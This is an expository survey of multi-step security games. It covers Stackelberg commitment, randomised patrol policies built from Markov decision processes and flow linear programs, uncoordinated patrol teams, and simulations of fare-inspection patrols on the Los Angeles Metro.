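# Security games over multiple time steps: planning and learning the defender's policy

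## Security games, commitment and Markov decision processes

A security game is a model from game theory in which a defender with too few guards to cover every target faces an attacker who chooses where to strike. The attacker can often study the defender's habits beforehand, so the defender has to randomise rather than follow a fixed routine. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used ARMOR, software built on this model, to place road checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs. The US Federal Air Marshal Service has used a similar system, IRIS, to assign marshals to flights.

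The basic security game ends after a single attack. Real patrols last for hours, and rangers and poachers meet season after season, so researchers have extended the game to many time steps. The defender's strategy then becomes a policy, a rule for what to do next in each situation. Finding a good policy is a planning problem if the defender knows how patrols unfold and what the attacker wants, and a learning problem if the defender has to estimate these from experience.

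### The one-shot game

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) sets out the basic game, in which a defender protects $n$ targets with $K$ resources, such as guards, dogs or patrol cars, and an attacker picks one target. Each target has four payoffs: one for each player if it is attacked while guarded, and one for each if it is attacked while unguarded. A guard always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. But the two players may value the targets differently, since the attacker may care about things that matter little to the defender, such as publicity or the cost of mounting the attack.

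A randomised strategy assigns a probability to every feasible placement of the guards. Its effect on the payoffs comes entirely through coverage, the probability $c_i$ that target $i$ has a guard. If a defender with two guards and three targets tosses a coin between guarding targets 1 and 2 and guarding targets 2 and 3, coverage is 0.5, 1 and 0.5. An attack on target $i$ then pays the defender, on average,

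$$U_d(i) = c_i\,U_d^{\text{covered}}(i) + (1-c_i)\,U_d^{\text{uncovered}}(i),$$

and the attacker's average payoff has the same form.

Suppose one guard protects two targets, a bank worth 2 to the attacker and a shop worth 1. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and an attack on a guarded target yields nothing. If the guard always stands at the bank, the attacker can gain 1 by attacking the shop. If the guard spends two thirds of the days at the bank and one third at the shop, in random order, the attacker gains an average of 2/3 at either target. No other split does better, because guarding one target more often raises the attacker's average gain at the other.

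The number of possible placements grows quickly with the number of guards, and ten guards and a hundred targets allow more than 17 trillion. *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) gives a method that avoids listing them. The method considers each target in turn and assumes that the attacker will choose it. A linear program (the maximisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints) then finds the best coverage for the defender that keeps that target the attacker's best option. The defender adopts the best of the $n$ solutions. The variables are the probabilities of each guard standing at each target, and the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, a classical result on matrices, ensures that some random choice among actual placements produces them. This guarantee can fail when one guard covers several targets,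 as an air marshal does on an outward and a return flight. If the marshals also differ in the tours they can fly, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

### Commitment

These calculations assume that the defender fixes a randomised strategy first and the attacker then responds to it. Fixing the strategy first is called commitment. Games with this order of play are called Stackelberg games, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The attacker learns the probabilities but not which action the defender will draw on a given day.

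A player can benefit from letting an opponent see their strategy. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012) illustrate this with a standard example in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*. The defender chooses a row and the attacker a column, and each cell lists the defender's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the defender plays U, which gives a higher payoff than D in either column. The attacker can work this out and plays L, so the defender gets 1. If the defender instead commits to D, the attacker gets 0 from L and 1 from R, so the attacker chooses R and the defender gets 2. Commitment matters because without it the defender would switch to U once the attacker had settled on R, and an attacker who expected the switch would go back to L.

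The defender does better still by mixing the rows. The attacker earns 0.5 from either column against an even mixture of U and D. If the attacker then plays R, the defender gets 3 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 2.5.

That figure depends on how the attacker breaks a tie. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is the defender's best commitment together with the attacker's best response, with ties broken in the defender's favour. The usual justification for this convention is that the defender can nearly enforce it. Playing D with probability 0.51 makes R strictly better for the attacker and lowers the defender's payoff by only 0.01. Without the convention, there would be no best commitment, because the defender could always do better by moving closer to the even mixture without reaching it.

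Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, fix the attacker's payoffs and draw the defender's at random from any continuous distribution. They show that, with probability one, the best commitment is unique and either involves no randomness or is unstable, meaning that the attacker has another best response that leaves the defender worse off. Shifting the probabilities slightly still secures nearly the full value against an exact best responder. It gives less protection against an attacker who makes small mistakes, because very near the tie between best responses, a small mistake can greatly reduce the defender's payoff. This problem does not arise when the players' payoffs are exact opposites, as with the bank and the shop, because every best response gives the defender the same payoff. The theorem also does not carry over directly to security games, where the defender has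 only two payoffs per target and the matrix is far from a free random draw. But the best coverage in a security game commonly leaves the attacker indifferent between several targets, so instability is a reasonable concern there too.

If the attacker has not been watching, the natural prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In the two-by-two game, the defender would have to choose between the even mixture and U. That game is not a security game, because both players prefer U to D in column L, whereas the players in a security game always disagree about whether the attacked target should have a guard. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in security games, if a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, every optimal commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The defender then need not know whether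 the attacker has done any surveillance. The result can fail if the attacker can hit several targets at the same time.

### Patrols as decision processes and games

A Markov decision process (MDP) models one decision-maker acting in steps under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for that transition. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) uses MDPs to plan ticket inspections on trains and gives a small example with one officer, two locations and three points in time. A state is a location together with a time. At each of the first two times, the officer can stay, which always works, or try to cross to the other location, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the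 officer in place.

A policy gives the probability of each action, based on the current state or on the history so far. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. In the officer's case, the state includes the time, so even a stationary policy can prescribe different moves early and late in the shift.

Planning in an ordinary MDP works backwards from the end. The value of a state is the most that the decision-maker can expect to earn from there on:

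$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + V(s')\bigr].$$

Suppose the only reward is 1 for being at location 2 at the final time. From location 1 with one step left, trying to cross earns 0.9 on average. With two steps left, trying immediately earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 on average, since a failed attempt leaves time for another.

An MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, but an attacker can exploit a defender who follows one. An attacker who knows that the officer heads for location 2 and stays there can strike location 1 at the final time and succeed 99 times in 100. The defender therefore has to randomise, and in some games the defender's policy also has to depend on the past.

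A stochastic game extends an MDP to include the opponent. It has several players, whose joint actions determine the rewards and the next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced such games in the early 1950s. Payoffs are usually multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so at a factor of 0.9, a gain of 1 two steps away is worth 0.81 today. In a harbour patrol, for example, the state is the position of a boat that moves between sites. The defender chooses where the boat goes next, and the attacker chooses at every step whether to wait or to strike a particular site.

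An extensive-form game is a tree of moves that records what each player knows at each point. Suppose a guard leaves base for the north or south gate, a chance move determines whether an emergency call delays the guard, and the attacker then picks a gate. If the attacker cannot see the guard leave, the attacker's decision points are grouped together, and the attacker must make the same choice at all of them. If the attacker can see which way the guard went, the decision points are grouped by direction, and the attacker can choose differently for each.

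The tree represents every history separately, whereas a stochastic game merges histories that lead to the same state. The two-location example has 12 possible transitions and 18 complete routes over two steps, a small difference. Over ten steps, it would have 60 transitions and 118,098 routes.

### Three ways in which time enters

An officer who stops to write a citation during a patrol misses the next train, which makes the rest of the printed schedule useless. The attacker may still be as simple as in the one-shot game, using the known probabilities to choose a place and time in advance. But the defender needs a plan that covers interruptions, which an MDP provides.

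The defender faces a different problem when the attacker can watch the patrol as it moves. Good average coverage of a site gives little protection if the attacker can wait until the patrol is far away. *On Dynamic Patrolling Security Games* separates an intruder who knows only the probabilities of the patrol routes from one who sees the guard's location at each step. Vorobeychik, An and colleagues, in *Computing Solutions in Infinite-Horizon Discounted Adversarial Patrolling Games*, argue that the second kind is realistic for the US Coast Guard, whose boats are in plain view.

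It is less clear that an attacker could also learn the whole policy. An attacker may work out the probabilities for a handful of checkpoints after some weeks of observation, but a policy has a separate set of probabilities for every state. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) states that surveillance would probably not reveal so large a strategy, but assumes full knowledge anyway because planning for a stronger attacker may give a more robust defence. That choice is defensible, but it can lower the defender's payoff when the players' payoffs are not opposites.

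Security games can also repeat over days or seasons. Fang, Stone and Tambe (2015), in *When Security Games Go Green*, describe a ranger who can guard one of two equally important areas each day and has chosen at random all year. Continuing to do so catches half of the snares. If the poachers revise their plans only every two weeks, based on the ranger's most recent behaviour, the ranger can do better by guarding the first area for two weeks and then the second. In the first two weeks the ranger catches half of the snares, and the poachers learn to avoid that area. They then put every snare in the second area, where the ranger catches them all, for an average of 75% over the month. The gain comes from the poachers' delay and lasts only until they adapt again.

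### What the defender may not know

When the defender commits to a strategy, the attacker needs to know that strategy but not the defender's payoffs. The defender needs much more information because it has to predict the attacker's response. In a game with several time steps, it also has to predict how the patrol will go.

The defender may not know the transition probabilities, such as the probability that an inspection makes an officer miss a train. The attacker does not influence many of these events, so the defender can estimate their frequencies by counting interruptions in old patrol logs. The defender can then plan with these estimates or for the worst case within a plausible range. Without logs, the defender can use reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, in the field or in a simulator.

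The attacker's payoffs are harder to estimate because nobody can observe them directly, but attacks reveal something about them. If an attacker who responds optimally chooses a well guarded target over a lightly guarded one, the well guarded target must be worth more to that attacker. The defender therefore needs either methods that infer payoffs from choices under different levels of coverage, or robust planning, which seeks a strategy that does tolerably under any payoffs still consistent with the evidence.

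Defenders often face more than one type of attacker. If the defender knows the possible types and their proportions, the problem is a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The defender commits to one strategy, each type responds in its own way, and the defender maximises its average payoff across the types. This is still planning, though the general problem is NP-hard. *An Efficient Heuristic Approach for Security Against Multiple Adversaries* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2007) takes this approach to unknown adversaries. If the proportions are unknown, the defender can start from a belief about them and revise it. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) combines such a belief over attacker profiles with reinforcement learning.

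When attackers change from round to round without a stable pattern, there may be no distribution to estimate. Online learning suits this case because it adjusts the strategy after every round. Its performance is measured by regret, the gap between the learner's total reward and that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) constructs a game in which a new coin toss sets the attack intensity every round, so no learner can predict it or expect a reward of more than 1/4 per round, however long the history.

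Finally, the attacker may not choose optimally. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, survey rules of behaviour that researchers have fitted to human choices. Under quantal response, better targets attract more attacks, but worse ones still attract some. A variant called SUQR (subjective utility quantal response) scores each target by a weighted sum of its coverage $c_i$, the attacker's reward $R_i$ and the attacker's penalty $P_i$, and gives the probability of attack as

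$$q_i = \frac{e^{w_1 c_i + w_2 R_i + w_3 P_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_1 c_j + w_2 R_j + w_3 P_j}}.$$

With a coverage weight of −5 and two targets that are identical except for their coverage, 0.3 and 0.7, about 88% of attacks are on the less guarded target. A perfectly rational attacker would always choose that target.

The usual method is to find the weights that make the recorded attacks most probable. The results are only as good as the rule itself. In one set of experiments with human subjects, the fitted weight on coverage was positive, which would mean that people preferred more heavily guarded targets, although the subjects were attacking targets with moderate to very low coverage. The researchers therefore changed the rule to account for how people misjudge probabilities.

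Planning and learning overlap throughout. A defender who does not know the attacker's payoffs can treat each possible set of payoffs as a type and assign it a probability, which makes the uncertainty part of a larger planning problem. Fang and colleagues first plan several rounds ahead for poachers whose weights they know. When they do not know the weights, they start with a probability distribution over them, plan with it, update it from the snares that rangers find, and plan again.

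## Computing a patrol policy when the transition probabilities are known

A defender who knows the transition probabilities needs a planning method that produces a suitably randomized policy, because an attacker can exploit a deterministic one. Early methods added randomness without modelling the attacker, and later methods included the attacker's response in the planning problem.

### Randomising a patrol without a model of the attacker

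*Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization* (Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, 2006) studies a defender who knows almost nothing about the attacker. In its example, a drone monitors a region in a humanitarian crisis and earns a reward for surveying each area. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the drone's policy and current state, but it assumes nothing about the attacker's aims. The drone gives up some reward to be harder to predict.

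Their method plans with frequencies instead of working backwards through the values of states. Let $w(s,a)$ be the average number of times per patrol that the drone is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Let $r(s,a)$ be the average reward for doing so, and $\alpha(s)$ the probability that the patrol starts in $s$. The best policy then solves the linear program

$$\max_{w \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,w(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a w(s,a) = \alpha(s) + \sum_{s',a'} T(s',a',s)\,w(s',a') \ \text{ for every } s.$$

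The constraint means that the drone acts in each state exactly as often as it starts or arrives there. The policy follows from the frequencies, since the probability of an action in a state is that action's share of the total:

$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{w(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} w(s,a')}.$$

Paruchuri and colleagues measure randomness by entropy. For a choice with probabilities $p_i$, the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. It is zero for a certain outcome and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, it is also a lower bound on the average number of yes-or-no questions that an observer needs to identify the outcome. The weighted entropy of a policy adds up the entropies of the choices at all states, each weighted by how often the drone visits the state:

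$$H(w) = -\sum_{s,a} w(s,a)\,\log \pi(s,a).$$

The defender could maximise the weighted entropy subject to a minimum reward $E_{\min}$. Paruchuri and colleagues describe it as neither convex nor concave in the frequencies, in which case a solver is not guaranteed to find the maximum. They therefore propose two approximations that can be solved with linear programs alone.

One of them, CRLP, blends two policies. It takes the frequencies $w^*$ of the best ordinary policy, which earns $E^*$, and the frequencies $\bar w$ of a policy that picks every action with equal probability, which earns $\bar E$. The blend is

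$$w_\beta = (1-\beta)\,w^* + \beta\,\bar w, \qquad \beta = \frac{E^* - E_{\min}}{E^* - \bar E}.$$

If the best policy yields a reward of 10, the uniform policy yields 4 and the defender needs 7, then $\beta$ is 0.5. The alternative, BRLP, requires the probability of each action in each state to be at least $\beta$ times its probability under the uniform policy, and adjusts $\beta$ by binary search until the reward meets the threshold. Unlike CRLP, BRLP lets the drone avoid some of the states that the uniform policy visits.

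On ten randomly generated surveillance problems with 28 to 40 states, directly maximising the entropy gave about 10% more entropy than BRLP, but BRLP ran seven times as fast. CRLP was four times as fast as BRLP but lost about 18% of the entropy. When the defender accepted half of the maximum reward, every method except CRLP reached the highest possible entropy.

The case for these approximations is weaker than it looked at the time, because the weighted entropy is concave and a standard convex solver can find its true maximum. It is concave because $w \log (w/W)$ is jointly convex in $w$ and the state's total $W$. Lack of concavity is a real difficulty for another measure in the same experiments, which gives every state equal weight however rarely the drone visits it.

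A more serious limitation is that entropy does not depend on how much each target is worth to the attacker. In the earlier example of the bank and the shop, maximizing entropy splits the guard's time evenly. The attacker then gains 1 on average by attacking the bank, compared with 2/3 under the best split.

In *Coordinating Randomized Policies for Increasing Security of Agent Systems*, Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues use entropy only for defenders with no information about the attacker. For a defender with partial information, they use a Bayesian Stackelberg game and the DOBSS solver, which is also the core of the ARMOR system at Los Angeles airport. DOBSS was designed for a defender who picks from a list of actions, which does not fit a patrol that can go wrong at every step.

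### Adding the attacker's response

*Game-theoretic Randomization for Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Jiang, Yin and colleagues, 2013) combined the MDP with the Stackelberg game, and Delle Fave and colleagues developed the method further. Each state is again a pair of a location and a time. Every transition moves forward in time, so a patrol passes through any state at most once, and $w(s,a)$ is therefore the probability that the officer reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there.

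The attacker knows the policy and chooses a single response to it, such as a place and time to strike, but cannot watch the patrol and revise that choice. Even so, finding the defender's best policy could be very hard. If payoffs depend on the officer's entire route, the best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the patrol.

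The way around this is to describe a policy only by how often each transition occurs. Let $x(s,a,s')$ be the probability that the officer reaches $s$, takes action $a$ and ends up in $s'$. Every policy, including one that depends on history, produces frequencies that satisfy

$$
\begin{aligned}
x(s,a,s') &= w(s,a)\,T(s,a,s') &&\text{for all } s,a,s',\\
\sum_{s',a'} x(s',a',s) &= \sum_a w(s,a) &&\text{for every } s \text{ between start and end},\\
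\sum_a w(s_0,a) &= 1, \qquad w(s,a)\ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

Every patrol begins in a dummy state $s_0$ and ends in a similar dummy state. The top line divides the probability of each action among its possible outcomes. The middle line is a flow constraint, which requires the probability of arriving in a state to equal the probability of acting there. One unit of probability therefore flows through the states from start to finish.

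These frequencies determine the average payoffs if the utilities are separable. This means that, for any given attack $\alpha$, the payoff from a route is the sum of separate contributions $U_d(s,a,s',\alpha)$ from its transitions. The defender's average payoff is then

$$\sum_{s,a,s'} x(s,a,s')\,U_d(s,a,s',\alpha),$$

and the attacker's has the same form. Two policies with the same frequencies give the same payoffs, whatever the relation between the officer's early and late moves.

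If the players' payoffs are exact opposites, the defender wants the highest payoff that holds against every attack. The following linear program computes it:

$$\max_{w,x,u}\; u + \sum_{s,a,s'} x(s,a,s')\,R(s,a,s') \quad\text{subject to}\quad u \le \sum_{s,a,s'} x(s,a,s')\,U_d(s,a,s',\alpha) \ \text{ for every } \alpha,$$

together with the flow constraints. The term with $R$ covers rewards unrelated to the attack, such as being free to help a lost child. Strictly speaking, these rewards mean that the payoffs are no longer opposites. But the attacker's choice has no effect on them, and Delle Fave and colleagues prove that the solution is still a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. With several types of attacker, the program has a separate $u$ for each type and weights it by the type's probability.

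When the payoffs are not opposites, the attack that is best for the attacker need not be the worst for the defender. With one type of attacker, the defender can solve one linear program per attack, as in the one-shot game. With five types and ten possible attacks, however, there are 100,000 combinations of responses. Delle Fave and colleagues therefore adapt the technique behind DOBSS. For each type $\lambda$ and attack $\alpha$, a variable $y_\lambda(\alpha)$ equals 1 if the type chooses that attack and 0 otherwise. For each type these variables add up to 1, and they satisfy

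$$0 \;\le\; v_\lambda - \sum_{s,a,s'} x(s,a,s')\,U_a^\lambda(s,a,s',\alpha) \;\le\; M\,\bigl(1-y_\lambda(\alpha)\bigr),$$

where $v_\lambda$ is the type's highest available payoff and $M$ is a large constant. Setting $y_\lambda(\alpha)$ to 1 makes the right-hand side zero, so only a best response can be chosen. The defender's objective multiplies $x$ by $y$, but extra variables can replace these products. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its size grows only polynomially with the MDP, although solving it can still take exponential time in the worst case.

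The same flows can describe an attacker who has to walk to the target. In *On Dynamic Patrolling Security Games*, the guard's moves always succeed, and the guard earns a reward at each step that depends on how visible the intruder is from the guard's position. An intruder who knows the patrol flow and fixes a route in advance solves a shortest-path problem in which the length of each step is the average exposure there. Replacing that problem with its dual, a linear program with the same optimal value, turns the game into a single linear program. If the intruder instead sees the guard at every step and changes route in response, the constraints multiply the guard's move probabilities by the intruder's expected future exposure. This makes the problem bilinear and much harder to solve to a guaranteed optimum.

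### One guard and two locations

In the earlier two-location example, crossings succeed with probability 0.9 and one guard starts at location 1 at time 0. The attacker picks a location and a time, either 1 or 2. If the guard is elsewhere at that time, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 1.

To put this in separable form, let a transition contribute 1 to the attacker's payoff if it ends at the time of the attack but at the other location, and 0 otherwise, so that only the transition into the attacked time step counts. Delle Fave and colleagues' version of the example assigns 1 to every transition that does not end in the attacked state. On a two-step patrol, this adds 1 to the attacker's payoff whatever the attack, which leaves the best policy unchanged but overstates the attacker's gain.

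If the guard tries to cross at time 0 with probability $m$, the probability that the guard is at location 2 at time 1 is $0.9m$. The attacker strikes wherever the guard is less likely to be.

| Probability of trying to cross | Coverage of location 1 at time 1 | Coverage of location 2 at time 1 | Attacker's best chance at time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 5/9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
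| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The best value of $m$ is 5/9. The flow into location 2 is then 5/9 × 0.9 = 1/2. The flow into location 1 is 4/9 from staying plus 5/9 × 0.1 = 1/18 from failed crossings, for a total of 1/2. If the guard stays put at time 1, both locations still have coverage 1/2 at time 2, and the attacker succeeds at most half the time. No policy can do better, because one guard's coverage of the two locations always adds up to 1.

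A planner who assumes crossings always work would choose $m = 1/2$ and expect equal coverage. Failed crossings reduce the real coverage of location 2 to 0.45, so an attacker who strikes there succeeds with probability 0.55.

The optimal frequencies are not unique. At time 1, the guard could also try to cross with the same probability from either location, since the flows in the two directions would cancel out. This makes no difference to an attacker who has already picked a time and place, but it could matter to one who is watching the guard.

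### From frequencies to patrol plans

The program's solution is a set of frequencies, which the defender must convert into instructions for the officer. As in the drone example, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $w(s,a)$ divided by the total frequency for that state. In the current example, the guard tries to cross from the starting state with probability 5/9. At location 2 at time 1, the frequency of staying and the total frequency are both 1/2, so the guard always stays. The defender can choose any instruction for a state that the patrol never reaches.

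This policy reproduces the intended frequencies. At the start, they are correct by construction. If they are correct up to some time, the probability of reaching each next state is also correct, and the policy divides that probability among the actions in the intended proportions. With separable utilities, the defender can therefore ignore history and use only the current place and time, with no loss of utility. If there are several units whose contributions add up, each can follow its own policy without communicating with the others.

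An officer following a randomized policy has to use a random-number generator at every state. The defender can instead draw an action for every state before the shift, which gives a deterministic plan that covers every contingency. Both methods give each possible patrol the same probability, because the officer never visits a state twice. In practice, a control room can first send the officer only the route for an uninterrupted shift, then send a new route from the officer's current state if an interruption occurs.

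Drawing plans in this way can produce a huge number of different ones. With 100 states and two possible actions in each, there are $2^{100}$. That is a problem for an agency that wants to rehearse each plan, so Delle Fave and colleagues give a procedure that finds a small set of plans with the same frequencies:

1. Pick a deterministic plan that uses only actions with positive frequency, and compute its own frequencies.
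2. Give the plan the largest probability at which its frequencies, multiplied by that probability, still fit within the remaining ones.
3. Subtract them, and repeat until nothing remains.

In the example, the procedure can assign probability 5/9 to the plan "try to cross, then stay wherever you are", which uses up all the flow through crossing. The remaining 4/9 goes to the plan "stay throughout". Each round reduces the frequency of at least one action in some state to zero, so the procedure never needs more plans than there are state-action pairs.

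### Payoffs that do not add up

Separability fails for ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro, the application for which Delle Fave and colleagues built the method. The "attackers" are regular passengers, with one type for each daily journey, who either buy a ticket or risk a fine. An inspector may check the same passenger on the train and again at the station, but a second check adds no revenue because the passenger pays at most one fine.

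Such repeats cannot be detected from frequencies alone. Suppose two possible checks would each catch every evader on a certain journey, and each takes place on half of all days. An evader is caught half the time if both checks happen on the same days, but every time if they always happen on different days, even though each check is just as frequent.

Delle Fave and colleagues respond by solving an easier problem in which a passenger can pay several fines on one trip. Let $f_\lambda(s,a,s')$ be the share of type-$\lambda$ passengers whom the inspectors check during a transition. The estimated detection probability is

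$$\hat P_\lambda = \sum_{s,a,s'} f_\lambda(s,a,s')\,x(s,a,s'),$$

summed over all units. It is never lower than the true probability. The revenue from each passenger is at most the ticket price, and at most the fine multiplied by $\hat P_\lambda$. Maximising revenue under these limits is a linear program, and its value is an upper bound on what any policy can earn, even one that coordinates all the units.

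The frequencies from this program still satisfy the flow constraints, so they yield a policy that officers can carry out. Simulating the policy with only one fine per trip gives its true revenue, and the gap between this revenue and the upper bound is the most by which the policy can fall short of the best. In simulations of the Metro lines, the revenue was always above 99% of the bound. This kind of method works less well when repeated coverage is common, because the gap is then wider.

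A more exact approach treats all the units as one decision-maker. A state of the joint MDP lists every unit's location and the time, and an action lists every unit's move. If one unit boards a train for two time steps while another stays put for one, extra states record that the first is still in transit. The payoff for each joint transition can depend on every unit's location, for example by counting a station as covered once even if two units are there. The units can also help each other, for example when one takes over an important target because an emergency has delayed another.

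Planning jointly for several units makes the problem much larger. With 20 stations, two units have 400 possible combinations of locations at any time, and six units have 64 million. The units also need to know one another's positions, which is often impractical underground. Delle Fave and colleagues considered separate policies for units whose payoffs interact, but left open how to compute them efficiently.

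### Teams that cannot communicate

Shieh, Jiang and colleagues, in *Unleashing Dec-MDPs in Security Games*, use decentralised MDPs for this problem, in which several agents share one reward but each acts on its own observations. Each patrol unit knows its own place and time, and its movements do not affect those of the others. Each unit at the scene of an attack has an independent probability $\xi$ of catching the attacker, so $k$ units catch the attacker with probability $1-(1-\xi)^k$. With $\xi = 0.6$, one unit provides a coverage of 0.6 and two provide 0.84. The benefit of a second unit therefore depends on whether the first has arrived, so separability fails.

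A team policy consists of one policy for each unit. The defender commits to a probability distribution over team policies and draws one before the shift. The units can then coordinate to some extent without radio contact, because they all know which team policy was drawn and what the others will try to do.

There are far too many team policies to list, so Shieh and colleagues use column generation, a method that starts with a few and adds others as needed. For each place and time $b$ that the attacker might choose, a linear program finds the best mixture of the policies on the list that makes $b$ the attacker's best response. Solving it also gives a price $y_{b'}$ for every place and time $b'$, the rate at which the defender's payoff would rise with additional coverage there. If $P_{b'}$ is the coverage that a new team policy provides, adding the policy can improve the mixture only if

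$$\sum_{b'} y_{b'}\,P_{b'} > z,$$

where $z$ is another price from the same program, attached to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. The method looks for the team policy with the largest sum, adds it to the list and solves the program again.

The search for a new policy is an ordinary team planning problem without an attacker, in which the units earn $y_{b'}$ multiplied by the coverage they provide at $b'$. A related method, double oracle, adds new strategies for the attacker as well.

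Even this team problem is NP-complete, so Shieh and colleagues plan for one unit at a time. The first unit plans as if it were alone. Each later unit plans with the policies of the earlier ones fixed, and its reward for visiting $b$ is the extra coverage that it is expected to add:

$$y_b \sum_k p_b(k)\,\xi(1-\xi)^k,$$

where $p_b(k)$ is the probability that $k$ of the earlier units are there. If $\xi$ is 0.6 and the first unit reaches a station with probability 0.9, a second unit adds 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.276 on average. This turns a team problem into a series of ordinary MDPs. The price is that the search can overlook a team policy that would have improved the mixture, so the final result may not be optimal.

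Shieh and colleagues tested the method on 30 randomly generated games per setting, on networks resembling metro lines. Reusing team policies from one linear program in the next made the computation ten times as fast. They also limited the number of new policies per program and left the most tempting targets until last, when the list of policies is longest. With all three shortcuts, the computation was 30 times as fast, and the defender's payoff fell by less than 3%. The method handled 35 targets, while three general solvers for decentralised MDPs, tested on the team problem alone, ran out of memory beyond two or four targets.

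The number of units was a tougher limit. *An extended study on addressing defender teamwork while accounting for uncertainty* (Shieh, Jiang and colleagues, 2016) reports a game with 16 units that took more than 50 minutes, most of it spent working out which of the 65,535 combinations of units might be at the same place. Counting at most four units per place during the search brought the time below 20 minutes with little loss. The coverage formula in these experiments can be computed without listing the combinations. Because the units move independently, the probability that none of them catches an attacker at $b$ is the product of $1-\xi p_i$ over all units, where $p_i$ is the probability that unit $i$ is there. The combinations need to be listed only when it matters which units meet, such as a dog team and a motorised patrol.

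Better team policies did not necessarily produce a better mixture. Shieh and colleagues repeatedly replanned each unit's policy given the others' until no policy changed. This improved individual team policies by up to about 7%, but the defender's final payoff barely changed and the computation took no less time. A mixture combines many team policies, so one can make up for gaps in another.

The model also includes events that the whole team hears about over an emergency channel. If a bomb threat takes one unit off patrol, the others switch to policies that account for its absence. When such events had a 5% chance of occurring at each time step, planning for them gave the defender a higher payoff than ignoring them.

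All of these methods rely on the transition probabilities being right. To see what happens when they are wrong, Shieh and colleagues planned for a 5% chance of delay and then evaluated the patrols with a 10% chance. The defender's payoff fell by more than 30%. The loss was below 10% when each unit used a soft-max rule, which chooses actions with probabilities

$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{e^{V(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{V(s,a')}},$$

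where $V(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Two actions worth 5 and 4 then have probabilities of 73% and 27%, so the unit still takes the second action some of the time if it turns out to be better. The percentages depend on where the payoff scale has its zero. In a further test on games with opposite payoffs between −10 and 10, the payoff fell by 1.5 with ordinary planning and by 0.6 with soft-max.

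Soft-max planning did worse than ordinary planning when the estimate of delays was correct. The soft-max rule maximises the reward plus the weighted entropy of the policy, the same trade-off that Paruchuri and colleagues proposed for the drone. The balance between the two depends on the units of the payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by ten makes the policy almost deterministic. A defender who uses the rule to guard against wrong estimates therefore has to choose the scale of the payoffs carefully.

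## The Los Angeles Metro simulations and field trial

The Los Angeles Metro has no ticket gates, so officers from the county sheriff's department check tickets on trains and at stations. The system had about 300,000 riders a day when this research began, and a 2007 consultants' report estimated that fare evasion cost $5.6 million. *TRUSTS* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) presented an early game-theoretic system for scheduling these patrols. The system drew a random schedule for each team before the shift, but the schedule did not cover what to do after a delay. In five trials by the sheriff's department, interruptions disrupted four of the schedules, and officers often abandoned the rest of the plan.

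Delle Fave and colleagues used a flow linear program to compute policies that account for delays. They compared these policies with simpler ones, first in simulation and then on real trains.

### Simulated patrols

The simulations use the timetables and passenger counts of four Metro lines. A ticket costs $1.50, the fine is $100, and a patrol unit checks three riders a minute. Simulated riders evade the fare when their chance of being checked is below 1.5%, because the expected fine is then less than the ticket price. Every check has the same probability of overrunning, and the unit checks nobody during the overrun.

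The MDP policy was tested against three alternatives. In two of them, a unit follows a fixed TRUSTS schedule until its first interruption. It then returns to base in one, and picks its remaining moves at random in the other. In the third, the unit picks every move at random from the start. In the main test, six units patrolled the Red line for three hours, and each delay lasted ten minutes.

| Method | Fall in revenue as the chance of delay rose from 0 to 25% | Evasion rate at a 5% chance of delay |
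|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, abandoned after an interruption | 75.4% | 74.3% |
| Fixed schedule, continued at random | 37.0% | 43.9% |
| Random moves throughout | almost none, from a low base | about 80% |
| MDP policy | 3.6% | barely higher than without delays |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 4.7% instead of 3.6% for the same setting, a difference too small to affect the comparison.

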